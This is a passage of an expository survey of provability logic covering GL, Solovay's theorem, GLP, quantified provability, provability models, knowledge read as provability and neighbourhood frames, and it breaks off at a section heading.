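The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, collects these principles. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the distribution principle, and Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Its rules let us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and □φ from φ. Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA under every realization, because each axiom and rule corresponds to something already established about Prov(x).

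Internal necessitation follows from Löb's axiom, so it does not have to be a separate axiom. Let χ be φ ∧ □φ. Since □χ implies □φ, φ implies □χ → χ. By necessitation and distribution, □φ implies □(□χ → χ). By Löb's axiom, this implies □χ, which implies □□φ.

GL also proves some principles that would be strange for knowledge or necessity. One is □◊φ → □ψ, for any φ and ψ. In arithmetical terms, if PA proved that even one sentence is consistent with PA, then PA would prove every sentence, because such a proof would also establish that PA is consistent.

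In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a theorem about self-reference in GL. Suppose that every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) lies inside a □. Then there is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ A(B), and all such formulas are equivalent in GL. If A(p) is ¬□p, then B is ¬□⊥. Gödel's self-referential sentence G is therefore provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, which does not refer to itself.

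### The frames of GL

In a Kripke frame, □φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world accessible from it. Löb's axiom is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every assignment of truth values to the sentence letters. This holds exactly when accessibility is transitive and there is no infinite chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. No world can therefore be accessible from itself, since repeating that world would produce an infinite chain.

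The smallest interesting example is a chain of three worlds a, b and c, where b and c are accessible from a, and c is accessible from b.

| World | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □p → p, with p true only at c | □p → p, with p false everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | false | true | true | true |
| b | false | true | false | true |
| c | true | false | true | false |

No world is accessible from c, so every formula that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥. Worlds a and b can each access a world where ⊥ is false, so ¬□⊥ is true at both. But □¬□⊥ is false at both, because c is accessible from each of them and ¬□⊥ is false at c. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ is therefore true at every world, and its translation is Gödel's second theorem: if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

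On this chain, □p → p fails only at the last world where p is false, because p is true at all later worlds, which makes □p true there. This is also why Löb's axiom holds. If □(□p → p) is true at a world, then □p → p holds at every accessible world, so none of them is the last world where p is false. This means p is true at every accessible world, so □p is true. The same reasoning works in branching frames because, without infinite chains, any nonempty set of worlds where p is false contains one from which no other member is accessible.

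Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is complete for these frames, and even for finite trees in which every world on a branch has access to all later ones. De Jongh and Kripke found the result independently. It gives a mechanical test for whether GL proves a formula, because it is enough to search trees up to a certain depth for a world where the formula is false.

*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) gave a machine-checked proof for GL alone. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) describes HOLMS, a library for the proof assistant HOL Light with machine-checked proofs of soundness and completeness for GL and three other normal modal logics. HOLMS can also decide whether one of these logics proves a given formula, and construct a countermodel if it does not. The soundness and completeness proofs connect axioms with frames, but a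 further theorem is needed to connect frames with provability in arithmetic.

### Solovay's theorem

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is arithmetically complete, which means that if PA proves the translation of φ under every realization, then GL proves φ. GL therefore contains every principle about provability in PA that one can express in this language and prove in PA.

Solovay showed that whenever GL does not prove φ, some realization turns φ into a sentence that PA does not prove. By Segerberg's theorem, such a φ is false at the root of some finite tree. We number the worlds of this tree from 1, starting at the root, and add a world 0 from which all the others are accessible.

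Now define a function h that moves through the tree one step at a time, starting at 0. At step n, h moves from its current world to an accessible world y if n is the code of a PA-proof that h does not end up at y. Otherwise it stays where it is. The tree is finite and h never moves backwards, so it eventually stops. Let λ_x be the sentence "h ends up at x". Since the definition of h refers to proofs about h, one needs the diagonal lemma to construct these sentences. PA proves three facts about them:

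- h ends up at exactly one world.
- If h ends up at x, then for every world y accessible from x, PA does not prove that h fails to end up at y. Any theorem has infinitely many proofs, so one would have turned up after h reached x and made it move.
- If h ends up at x and x is not 0, then PA proves that h ends up at some world accessible from x. PA can verify that h reached x, and h moved there only because PA had proved that it would not stay.

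*Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) observes that each λ_x is logically simple. It combines a statement that h reaches x at some step with a statement that h does not leave x at any later step.

The realization translates each letter p as "h ends up at one of the worlds where p is true". Induction on the length of ψ then shows that, for every world x other than 0, PA proves λ_x → ψ* if ψ is true at x, and λ_x → ¬ψ* if ψ is false at x. The □ψ case uses the facts above. If □ψ is true at x, ψ is true at every world accessible from x. When h ends up at x, PA proves that h ends up at one of those worlds, so PA proves ψ*. If □ψ is false at x, ψ is false at some accessible world y, and PA proves λ_y → ¬ψ*. If PA proved ψ*, it would prove that h does not end up at y, which contradicts the second fact.

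Since φ is false at the root, PA proves λ_1 → ¬φ*. If PA also proved φ*, it would prove that h does not end up at 1, and a proof of this would make h leave 0. But h never leaves 0, because if it ended up anywhere else, PA would have proved the false statement that it does not end up there, and PA proves only truths. So PA does not prove φ*.

For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. A countermodel has a root, 1, and two end worlds, 2 and 3, with p true only at 2. The realization translates p as λ_2, "h ends up at 2". By Solovay's argument, PA does not prove □λ_2 ∨ □¬λ_2. So PA proves neither λ_2 nor ¬λ_2, since by necessitation a proof of either would give a proof of the disjunction.

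*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states a uniform version of the theorem, in which a single realization, or choice of sentences for the letters, gives an unprovable translation of every formula that GL does not prove. It also states Solovay's second theorem, that a stronger logic, GLS, proves exactly the formulas whose translations are true under every realization, whether or not PA proves those translations. GLS adds □φ → φ to GL but does not allow necessitation for formulas that depend on it.

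### Frames as a calculating device

Segerberg proved GL complete for its frames without knowing that it had anything to do with arithmetic. His theorem would still hold if Prov(x) obeyed other principles. One needs Solovay's theorem to conclude from a small tree that PA does not prove some statement about its own theorems.

The worlds in such a tree also do not represent ways things might be for someone reasoning about arithmetic. In Solovay's proof, each world x corresponds to a sentence λ_x, and all of these sentences except λ_0 are false. Each of the false sentences is consistent with PA, so it is true in some nonstandard model, but we can understand □ without treating those models as real alternatives.

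The completeness proof does not even need Kripke semantics. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) replaces countermodels with failed proof searches. It describes the search as a game between a verifier, who tries to show that a formula has a proof, and a refuter, who tries to prevent this. The game always ends, so exactly one of them has a winning strategy. If the refuter has one, it gives a finite tree, which Becker and Sierra Miranda embed in arithmetic much as Solovay did. Here h moves only to immediate successors in the tree, and accessibility is not transitive. The tree, read as a Kripke model, need not satisfy every theorem of GL, but it satisfies enough of them to show that the formula is unprovable.

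*Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) changes a different part of the proof. It still embeds finite Kripke models in arithmetic, but constructs the required sentences without Solovay's fixed points.

### Several provability operators

Frames match GL very well, but they are not essential to provability logic, as Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP shows. GLP has infinitely many provability operators, [0], [1], [2] and so on. One can read [0] as provability in PA, and [1] as provability in PA plus all true sentences stating that every number has a particular property checkable by calculation. The higher operators add true sentences with more alternations between "for all" and "there is".

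Each operator obeys the principles of GL. There are also two principles linking neighbouring operators:

- [n]φ → [n+1]φ. A theory with more axioms proves at least as much.
- ¬[n]φ → [n+1]¬[n]φ. For n = 0, the statement that PA does not prove φ means that no number codes a PA-proof of φ. If this is true, it is one of the extra axioms used for [1].

Japaridze proved in the 1980s that GLP is arithmetically complete, but no class of Kripke frames has exactly the theorems of GLP as its valid formulas. Suppose that GLP is valid on some frame with accessibility relations for [0] and [1], and that u is [1]-accessible from w. By the first linking principle, u is also [0]-accessible from w. The second linking principle requires that any world [0]-accessible from w is also [0]-accessible from u. Since u is one of those worlds, it is [0]-accessible from itself, which Löb's axiom for [0] rules out. So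 no world is [1]-accessible from any world, and [1]⊥ is true everywhere. But [1]⊥ is not a theorem of GLP, because PA plus any set of true sentences is consistent.

Becker and Sierra Miranda explain that Japaridze used two Kripke models at once so that neither had to satisfy all the conflicting conditions. They study a related logic, ER, which has two provability operators. One of its axioms, □₁(□₀φ → φ), means that the theory for □₁ proves that whatever the theory for □₀ proves is true. As a condition on frames, this axiom would require every □₁-accessible world to be □₀-accessible from itself, so ER has the same problem. Carlson's earlier proof for ER used models of a weaker logic, and Albert Visser's added a topology to the frames. Becker and Sierra Miranda's proof needs only finite trees because it does not express any axiom as a condition on accessibility.

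GLP also has topological models, but its operators already have a meaning without them, since [n]φ translates into a definite statement of arithmetic.

### Quantifiers and Vardanyan's theorem

The translation also works for formulas with quantifiers, where a realization assigns an arithmetical formula to each predicate letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ∀x□∃y(y=x) as an unproblematic example of quantifying into a modal context, which Quine objected to. The formula means that for each number n, PA proves ∃y(y=n), with the numeral for n in place of x. This general statement is true, and PA proves it.

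In 1986, however, V. A. Vardanyan proved that no machine can list the quantified formulas whose translations are always provable in PA, so no reasonable set of axioms can have exactly these formulas as its theorems. *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1* (2026) recalls that the set is Π⁰₂-complete. A Π⁰₂ set is one with a definition of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", followed by a condition one can check by calculation. This set has such a definition, because a formula belongs to it if for every realization there is a PA-proof of the translation. Vardanyan showed that the set is also as complex as any Π⁰₂ set. For formulas without quantifiers, the definition has the same form, but Solovay's theorem makes it possible to decide membership by a finite search through trees.

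The quantified □ has exact truth conditions but cannot be axiomatized, unlike Epistemic Arithmetic's knowledge operator K, which has a short list of accepted axioms but no agreed truth conditions.

*No Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, by Visser and Maartje de Jonge, extended Vardanyan's result to many other theories. Restricting the language can avoid the result, though. *Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (2020) introduced QRC1, whose formulas contain conjunction, ∀ and ◊ but no negation or implication. QRC1 proves statements of the form "ψ follows from φ". For example, it proves that ∀x◊φ follows from ◊∀xφ. This means that if it is consistent with PA that every number satisfies φ, then for each number, it is consistent with PA that the number satisfies φ. Without negation and implication, formulas can stand for whole arithmetical theories instead of single sentences.

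*An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (2021) proves that QRC1 is arithmetically complete for every sound theory that a machine can list and that includes a certain weak fragment of PA. The 2026 paper shows that the logic is NP-complete, so a program can decide whether a statement is one of its theorems. It also explains that Vardanyan's proof combines codes for computations with self-reference, a construction that the restricted language does not allow. QRC1 therefore restores a list of axioms and a decision procedure for part of quantified provability logic, but it cannot express Löb's axiom, which contains an implication inside □.

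### Worlds that carry theories

□φ could be read more directly, without arithmetic, as "T proves φ", where T is a theory in the propositional modal language itself. Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda (2025), in *Provability Models*, show that no single T makes exactly the theorems of GL true. Either ¬□⊥ or □⊥ is true, depending on whether T is consistent, but GL proves neither. They attribute this mainly to the fact that such a theory cannot simulate Kripke models as PA does. But this proof also applies to PA if we ask which formulas are true, since ¬□⊥ is true of PA too. PA corresponds to GL because Solovay's theorem concerns what PA proves about its own provability, whereas a propositional theory cannot describe its own proofs.

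Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda therefore define a provability model as a Kripke model together with a theory T_w for each accessible world w. □φ is true at a world if φ is derivable in the theory of every world accessible from it, whereas in a Kripke model φ would have to be true at those worlds. Each theory includes classical logic. Each T_w must also prove any formula whose letters all occur inside □ if, for some world u from which w is accessible, the formula is true at every world accessible from u.

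Rules for the theories can then replace conditions on the frame. Suppose every theory lets one infer □φ from φ. If □φ is true at w, every accessible theory proves φ and therefore □φ, so □□φ is true at w, even if accessibility is not transitive. Now suppose every theory also obeys Löb's rule, which lets one infer φ from □φ → φ. If □(□φ → φ) is true at w, every accessible theory proves □φ → φ and therefore φ, so □φ is true at w, even if the frame contains infinite chains.

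For example, suppose w is accessible from itself, which no frame for GL allows, and no other world is accessible from w. If T_w were consistent, ¬□⊥ would be true at w. Since w is the only world accessible from w, T_w would have to prove ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's rule, T_w would then prove ⊥, so it must be inconsistent. It therefore proves every formula, and □⊥ is true at w although ⊥ is false there.

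Any Kripke model can be turned into a provability model by letting T_w contain the formulas true at w, so an obvious objection is that provability models are just Kripke models with new labels. Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda concede this for S4, where their conditions make the two equivalent, but reply that provability models for GL can be constructed independently. Given any tree without infinite chains, with any set of formulas attached to each accessible world, there is a smallest way to extend these sets to theories that form a provability model with necessitation. If u is the only world accessible from w, and p is attached to u although p is false there, then □p is true at w in the provability model but false in the underlying Kripke model.

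The reply shows that new models exist, but not that they are needed to prove GL complete. In fact, Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda derive completeness for finite models from the known result about Kripke models. They also show that if the tree and the attached sets are finite, one can decide which formulas are true at each world. GL is complete for these models too, as they prove.

Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda's result for infinite sets of premises is better evidence that the new models are useful. They prove that whatever follows from a set of premises in these models, even an infinite set, has a proof in GL from those premises. This fails for the frames of GL, as the set containing ◊p₀, □(p₀ → ◊p₁), □(p₁ → ◊p₂) and so on shows. GL derives no contradiction from this set, because a proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite number of these can be true together at a world of some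 GL frame. But they can all be true together only if there is an infinite chain of worlds where p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on are true in turn, which the frames of GL exclude. Provability models can contain such chains, because Löb's rule serves the purpose that excluding them serves in GL frames.

The models of GL can also give truth conditions for the operator φ ▷ ψ, which means that PA plus φ can interpret PA plus ψ. The usual semantics adds a relation between worlds, but provability models define the operator's truth directly from what the theories prove.

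For GLP, each world has a separate theory for each operator [n]. The principle ¬[n]φ → [n+1]¬[n]φ now requires that if ¬[n]φ is true at w, the [n+1]-theory of every [n+1]-accessible world proves ¬[n]φ. Because this condition concerns theories as well as accessibility, it removes the conflict between frame conditions, and GLP is sound and complete for these models.

These models explain less about GLP than finite trees do about GL. In the completeness proof, the worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas that contain all the theorems of GLP, and the proof takes the theories from those sets, so one must already have the logic to build the model. Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda leave open whether GLP is complete for a class of provability models in which one can decide what is true at each world.

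## Can knowledge that is always true be read as provability?

Reading the knowledge operator K as provability would give it exact truth conditions, which the provability operator □ has and K lacks. Kurt Gödel explored this reading in a short note in 1933 and found that K cannot mean provability in a fixed formal theory, because K is factive and the agent knows that it is.

### Gödel's note of 1933

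Intuitionists hold that a statement is true only if it has a proof. In the early 1930s Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov explained the logical connectives in these terms. A proof of A ∧ B is a proof of A and a proof of B, a proof of A ∨ B is a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof of A → B is a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, points out that these clauses explain little if "proof" means proof in the intuitionistic system they are supposed to justify. Gödel wanted to explain intuitionistic logic through provability in classical mathematics instead.

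Gödel added a provability operator to classical logic and gave it the S4 principles, so we can write it as K. His translation puts K in front of every part of an intuitionistic formula. For example, p ∨ ¬p becomes K(Kp ∨ K¬Kp), which means that p is either provable or provably unprovable. S4 does not prove this, just as intuitionistic logic does not prove p ∨ ¬p. J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski later showed that intuitionistic propositional logic proves a formula if and only if S4 proves its translation. Ivan Orlov had described such a translation in 1928, but his system was weaker than S4.

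K cannot mean provability in a fixed theory. To see why, suppose Kφ means "T proves φ", where T is a consistent theory that includes PA and whose theorems a machine can list.

1. S4 proves Kφ → φ for every φ, and its necessitation rule then gives K(Kφ → φ).
2. Let φ be 0=1. The conditional K(0=1) → 0=1 now means "if T proves 0=1, then 0=1".
3. Since T refutes 0=1, this conditional is equivalent in T to "T does not prove 0=1", which states that T is consistent.
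4. K(K(0=1) → 0=1) therefore means that T proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

A theory T may prove only true statements and still fail to prove some instances of "if T proves φ, then φ", as Löb's theorem shows for PA. An agent whose knowledge is exactly what such a theory proves has factive knowledge but does not know that it is factive.

Artemov describes two problems that Gödel's note left open. One was to find the logic of formal provability, which Solovay's theorem later showed to be GL. The other was to find a kind of provability that obeys S4.

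### True and provable

The simplest solution is to read Kφ as φ ∧ □φ, "φ is true and PA proves φ". PA can verify each S4 principle on this reading:

- Factivity is the tautology φ ∧ □φ → φ.
- If φ → ψ and φ are both true and provable, then ψ is true, and joining the two proofs gives a proof of ψ.
- For introspection, suppose φ and □φ. Internal necessitation gives □□φ, and with □φ this gives □(φ ∧ □φ). So Kφ is both true and provable.
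- If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, and so it proves Kφ.

Known factivity is now harmless, because K(Kφ → φ) only requires PA to prove φ ∧ □φ → φ, which is a tautology. When φ is 0=1, PA can refute K(0=1) by refuting 0=1, without showing that 0=1 is unprovable. The agent therefore knows that it does not know 0=1, but this no longer amounts to knowing that PA is consistent.

This reading also satisfies a principle that S4 does not prove, Grzegorczyk's axiom K(K(φ → Kφ) → φ) → φ. We can check this on the frames of GL, where Kφ is true at a world if φ is true there and at every accessible world. Suppose K(K(φ → Kφ) → φ) is true at some world but φ is false there. Then K(φ → Kφ) must also be false there, so φ → Kφ fails at some accessible world. At that world φ is true but Kφ is false, so φ is false at some further world. The same argument applies to this further world, and repeating it gives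 an infinite chain, which the frames of GL do not contain.

Adding the axiom to S4 gives the logic S4Grz. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos, among others, proved in the 1970s that S4Grz proves a formula if and only if PA proves all its translations, so S4Grz is exactly the propositional logic of "true and provable".

S4 allows an agent to know that a particular sentence φ is absolutely undecidable, but S4Grz does not. In S4, two worlds that are accessible from themselves and each other can disagree about φ, which makes K(¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ) true at both. S4Grz rules this out, as can be seen by reading K as "true and provable in PA". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both φ and ¬φ, so whichever was true would also be provable, and therefore known. So ¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ implies that PA is consistent. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot prove ¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ either.

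The reading extends to the full language of Epistemic Arithmetic (EA), including quantifiers. Kφ(x) means that φ is true of x and that PA proves φ with the numeral for x inserted. Every formula of EA then translates into a formula of arithmetic, so induction holds for formulas containing K. Reinhardt's interpretation has the same form but uses PA with a truth predicate.

PA proves only truths, so the sentences that are true and provable are the theorems of PA, which a machine can list. The knower is therefore a machine, but it does not know that it is one. Let φ(x) be "x ∉ W_x". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so Kφ(x) would be equivalent to x ∉ W_x, and no machine can list the numbers x that satisfy this condition. This argument can be formalized in PA, so if PA proved ∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e), it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness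 theorem rules out. The strong mechanistic thesis is therefore false on this reading, even though the knower is a machine.

As an account of informal provability, this reading shares a fault with the intended structure of EA, because in both the agent does not know that PA is consistent. It also makes knowledge factive in the wrong way, by adding truth to provability as a separate condition, whereas an informal proof of φ is supposed to establish that φ is true. The reading replaces informal provability with a formal notion that obeys the same axioms.

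### The Logic of Proofs

Another solution is to name the proof explicitly. In a 1938 lecture in Vienna, Gödel suggested replacing "φ is provable" with "t is a proof of φ", but the text was not published until 1995. By then Artemov had independently developed the Logic of Proofs (LP), in which t:φ is read as "t is a proof of φ".

The term t can be a variable, which stands for an arbitrary proof, or a constant, which stands for a proof of an axiom. Three operations build more complex terms:

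- Application: s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). If s proves a conditional and t proves its first half, s·t proves the second half.
- Sum: s:φ → (s+t):φ and t:φ → (s+t):φ. The proof s+t proves everything that s or t proves.
- Checking: t:φ → !t:(t:φ). The term !t stands for a proof that t proves φ.

LP also has the axioms of classical propositional logic and the axiom t:φ → φ. For each axiom A, it lets us assert c:A for a constant c.

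In the arithmetical semantics, every term t denotes a number, and t:φ means that this number codes a PA-proof of φ. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) notes that, unlike an ordinary proof, a single "proof" here may prove several formulas, as the sum operation requires.

PA proves every sentence of the form "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", where n is a particular number. If n does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the conditional. If n does not, PA can prove by calculation that it does not, and the conditional follows. This argument fails for "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ", because there is no particular number to check. Known factivity becomes c:(x:φ → φ), which says that c is a proof of "if x is a proof of φ, then φ". This is true for each choice of x and does not imply that PA proves its own consistency.

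The realization theorem connects LP with S4. If we replace every term in a theorem of LP with K, we get a theorem of S4. Artemov proved the converse, that for any theorem of S4 we can replace each K with a suitable term to get a theorem of LP. For example, S4 proves Kp ∨ Kq → K(Kp ∨ Kq). We let x and y be the given proofs of p and q, and find a term for the K in front of the bracket:

1. Let a and b be constants for two axioms of propositional logic, so that a:(x:p → (x:p ∨ y:q)) and b:(y:q → (x:p ∨ y:q)).
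2. If x:p, then !x:(x:p) by checking, and (a·!x):(x:p ∨ y:q) by application.
3. If y:q, then (b·!y):(x:p ∨ y:q) in the same way.
4. By sum, the term a·!x + b·!y works in both cases.

The explicit theorem is x:p ∨ y:q → (a·!x + b·!y):(x:p ∨ y:q). It shows how to construct the new proof from whichever old proof we have. This comes closer to Heyting's clause for implication than EA does. Horsten concedes that EA's language cannot express the transformation of one proof into another, and that translations into EA therefore do not fully preserve the meaning of intuitionistic statements.

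The original LP has no quantifiers. Artemov and Tatiana Yavorskaya later developed a first-order version that covers first-order S4, but this does not by itself interpret EA, which also has induction for formulas containing K. The knower is a machine in the sense that everything with a proof t is a theorem of PA. But LP cannot express that a machine lists these theorems. Artemov observes that it also cannot express Gödel's second theorem, which GL can express.

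Sources disagree about whether LP does what Gödel intended. According to *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014), Gödel proposed in 1938 to read t:φ as "t is a proof of φ in PA". But *A joint logic of problems and propositions* (2025) quotes him speaking of proofs "understood not in a particular system, but in the absolute sense". On this evidence, LP gives S4 an exact provability semantics, as Artemov says, but uses a different notion of proof from Gödel's.

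### Flagg's realizability

Robert Flagg's interpretation, published in 1985, uses computer programs instead of formal proofs. He wanted to show that EA is consistent with an epistemic version of Church's Thesis:

K∀n∃mKφ(n,m) → ∃eK∀n∃m(machine e outputs m on input n ∧ Kφ(n,m))

Suppose the agent knows that for every n there is an m for which it knows φ(n,m). The thesis states that there is then a particular machine that the agent knows will compute such an m from each n. The version Halbach and Horsten studied requires only that some machine does this, whether or not the agent knows that it does.

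Flagg built on the realizability method that Stephen Kleene introduced in 1945, in which numbers serve as evidence for statements. *Verifiers and Generators* (Barenbaum, 2026) gives two of Kleene's clauses. A number realizes A ∧ B if it codes a pair of realizers, one for A and one for B. It realizes A → B if it codes a program that turns every realizer of A into a realizer of B. A realizer of ∀n∃mφ(n,m) is a program that takes n and returns a suitable m together with a realizer of φ(n,m). This makes an intuitionistic form of Church's Thesis true, because the realizer already contains the required program.

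Kleene's method suits intuitionistic arithmetic, but EA is classical. PA proves that every n either belongs to W_n or does not. A realizer of this statement would be a program that decides which, but no such program exists. In *Realizability Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic*, Rin and Walsh (2015) reconstruct and generalize Flagg's solution to this problem. They evaluate each sentence relative to a set D of numbers. If X is the set of an equation's realizers in Kleene's sense, then its realizers relative to D are the programs that, given any program that maps X into D, return a member of D. This is a form of double negation, (X → D) → D, with D in place of falsehood.

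When D is empty, every number is such a realizer if X has a member, and no number is if X is empty. Only the truth value remains, and any other information in the original realizers is lost. When D is X itself, the program that returns its input maps X to D, so applying a realizer to this program gives a member of X and recovers the original information.

A sentence is valid if a single number realizes it relative to every D. To interpret Kφ, we take the numbers that realize φ relative to every D, then apply the same double negation. Knowledge therefore requires evidence that does not depend on D, which preserves the computational information that classical truth loses. Rin and Walsh prove that the S4 principles and the epistemic Church's Thesis are valid.

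They also prove that the Barcan formula, ∀xKφ → K∀xφ, is not valid. If machine n never lists n, the agent knows, for each step, that the machine has not listed n by that step. If the Barcan formula were valid, the agent would then know that the machine never lists n. So for every n, it would know whether n belongs to W_n. Applying the formula again would combine these into one general piece of knowledge, whose realizer would be a program that decides membership for every n, and no such program can exist.

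The interpretation covers quantifiers, with a restriction. EA allows the inference from ∀xφ(x) to φ(y) with y free, while Rin and Walsh's theory EA° has only the general statement ∀y(∀xφ(x) → φ(y)). EA's inference fails for "y exists", because a realizer must produce y, and no single program can produce every number without being told which one. Flagg had stated his result for full EA. Rin and Walsh trace the difference to his use of the number n itself as the only realizer of n=n, which would prevent x=x from being valid. This affects Flagg's model, but full EA is still consistent with the version of the thesis that Halbach and Horsten studied, because their translation does not use realizability. *Flagg realizability in arithmetic*, by Nicolas Goodman, reports that Carlson had announced another consistency proof for a form of the thesis.

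The agent is not a machine, although programs supply its evidence. If n ∉ W_n is true, "n ∈ W_n" has no realizers in Kleene's sense, and a fixed program realizes its negation relative to every D. The agent therefore knows every true sentence of the form n ∉ W_n, and no machine can list exactly these sentences. For the same reason, the agent knows that PA is consistent. Rin and Walsh also show that whenever the agent does not know a sentence, it knows that it does not. Moore's ideal agent also has this property, which no machine whose knowledge includes PA can have.

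This structure also helps to assess John Myhill's version of the thesis, which drops the first K. Horsten objected that there might be a separate proof for each value of a function but no algorithm that produces them. In Flagg's structure, this happens with membership in W_n. For each particular number n, the agent knows either n ∈ W_n or n ∉ W_n. But the single statement that this holds for all n is not valid, because it would require one program that works for every n.

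Horsten also doubts Flagg's version because it seems to assume that the only way to prove that every n has an m with φ(n,m) provable is to give an algorithm. A proof by contradiction might establish this without an algorithm, though he finds it hard to imagine an example. The converse of the thesis is doubtful too. A function that always has the value 1 if ψ is true and always has the value 0 if ψ is false is computable either way, but if ψ is absolutely undecidable, no value of the function is provable under this description. Horsten therefore proposes a version that quantifies over functions and requires only that the function have some suitable description. The consistency proof does not settle these objections, because a consistent thesis can still be a poor formalization of Church's thesis.

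Rin and Walsh extend the method from ordinary programs to other models of computation, and from arithmetic to set theory. Earlier work used K to explain computability. Rin and Walsh acknowledge that they do the reverse and use computability to explain K, "at least in the minimal sense of providing a semantics for it". Unlike proofs, realizers cannot in general be checked, because, as Barenbaum notes, checking that a program realizes A → B would mean testing it on infinitely many inputs. Flagg's agent can therefore have evidence for n ∉ W_n that nobody could recognize as evidence, so the interpretation does not capture informal provability either.

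### Informal proofs

In his 2009 essay *On Formal and Informal Provability*, Hannes Leitgeb distinguishes the proofs mathematicians give from derivations in a formal system. Mathematicians write in ordinary language extended with symbols, and they rely on what their terms mean. A derivation is a sequence of formulas, and its correctness depends only on their form and on a fixed list of axioms and rules. Informal proof has no such list, since mathematicians can come to accept new axioms by reflecting on the concepts involved. The informal argument that PA is consistent uses the fact that its axioms are true, which PA cannot state.

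Mathematicians can formalize their proofs. For example, *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem. But this supports only the claim that each informal proof has a version in some formal system, and it does not follow that one system contains versions of them all. If such a system exists and a machine can list its theorems, informal provability in arithmetic has the same extension as a formal notion, meaning that both apply to the same sentences.

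Informal provability could coincide with provability in some theory T without anyone being able to prove it, even though S4 clashes with formal provability. For example, "PA proves φ" and "φ is true and PA proves φ" apply to the same sentences, yet the first obeys GL and the second S4Grz, because PA cannot prove that they coincide. The difference in logic shows that informal and formal provability differ in content, which is enough for Leitgeb's distinction, but they may still have the same extension. Horsten treats content and extension as separate questions in his 2005 paper, and describes its tone as "somewhat dejected" because he sees so little progress.

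A formalist can hold that evidence for a statement is simply a derivation in a chosen system. Barenbaum points out that a program can then recognize evidence by checking derivations. But one can no longer ask whether the system is sound, because its statements have no meaning apart from their derivations. This is a serious drawback for an interpretation of K, since factivity is the claim that whatever the agent can prove is true.

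## When are neighbourhoods needed instead of accessible worlds?

In any Kripke frame, if □(φ → ψ) and □φ are true at a world, so is □ψ. Some operators, such as high probability, do not work this way. Suppose a lottery has three tickets, a, b and c, and exactly one of them wins, each with probability 1/3. Let □φ mean that φ has a probability of at least 2/3. Then b probably loses and c probably loses, but it is not probable that both lose, because that happens only if a wins.

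Neighbourhood frames can describe operators like this one. They are also needed for some formulas that express provability in arithmetic, because the theorems of PA alone do not determine which modal principles "provable" obeys.

### Lists of sets of worlds

Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently developed neighbourhood semantics, according to *(Non-)well-founded derivations in the provability logic GLP* (Shamkanov, 2025). Each world x in a neighbourhood frame has a list N(x) of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods. □φ is true at x exactly when the set of worlds where φ is true is in N(x). The other connectives work as in Kripke models.

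The lottery needs three worlds, each named after the ticket that wins in it. Each world has the same list, which contains every set of at least two worlds. Let p mean "c loses" and q mean "a wins".

| Formula | Worlds where it is true | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| p | a, b | yes |
| p → q | a, c | yes |
| q | a | no |

So □p and □(p → q) are true at every world, and □q is false at every world.

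Each modal principle below is valid on a frame if and only if the list of every world x meets the corresponding condition. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (Kogure, 2025) gives the conditions for C, P and D, and the others follow in the same way from the definition of □.

| Name | Principle | Condition on x's list |
|---|---|---|
| N | □¬⊥ | It contains the set of all worlds. |
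| M | □(φ ∧ ψ) → □φ | If it contains a set, it contains every larger set that includes it. |
| C | □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ ∧ ψ) | If it contains two sets, it contains their intersection. |
| P | ¬□⊥ | It does not contain the empty set. |
| D | ¬(□φ ∧ □¬φ) | It never contains both a set and its complement. |
| Factivity | □φ → φ | Every set on it contains x. |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | If it contains U, it contains the set of worlds that have U on their lists. |

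C requires the list to contain the intersection of any two of its sets, because φ ∧ ψ is true exactly where φ and ψ are both true. If the list contains U and V but not their intersection, C fails when p is true exactly on U and q exactly on V. The lottery's lists meet every condition except those for C and factivity. Factivity fails at world c, where c wins although it is probable that c loses.

A Kripke frame is a special case of a neighbourhood frame. Let x's list contain every set that includes all the worlds accessible from x. Then □φ is true at x exactly when φ is true at all those worlds. These lists satisfy N, M and C, which together give the principle □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Conversely, any finite neighbourhood frame that satisfies N, M and C comes from a Kripke frame, because the intersection of all the sets on x's list is itself on the list, and its members are the worlds accessible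 from x.

The converse can fail for infinite frames. Suppose there is a world for each natural number, and every world's list contains exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many worlds. These lists satisfy N, M and C, but no world belongs to every set on a list, so no world would be accessible from any world in a matching Kripke frame. □⊥ would then be true everywhere, but it is false everywhere under these lists. Neighbourhoods can therefore matter even for normal modal logics.

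### Equivalent sentences

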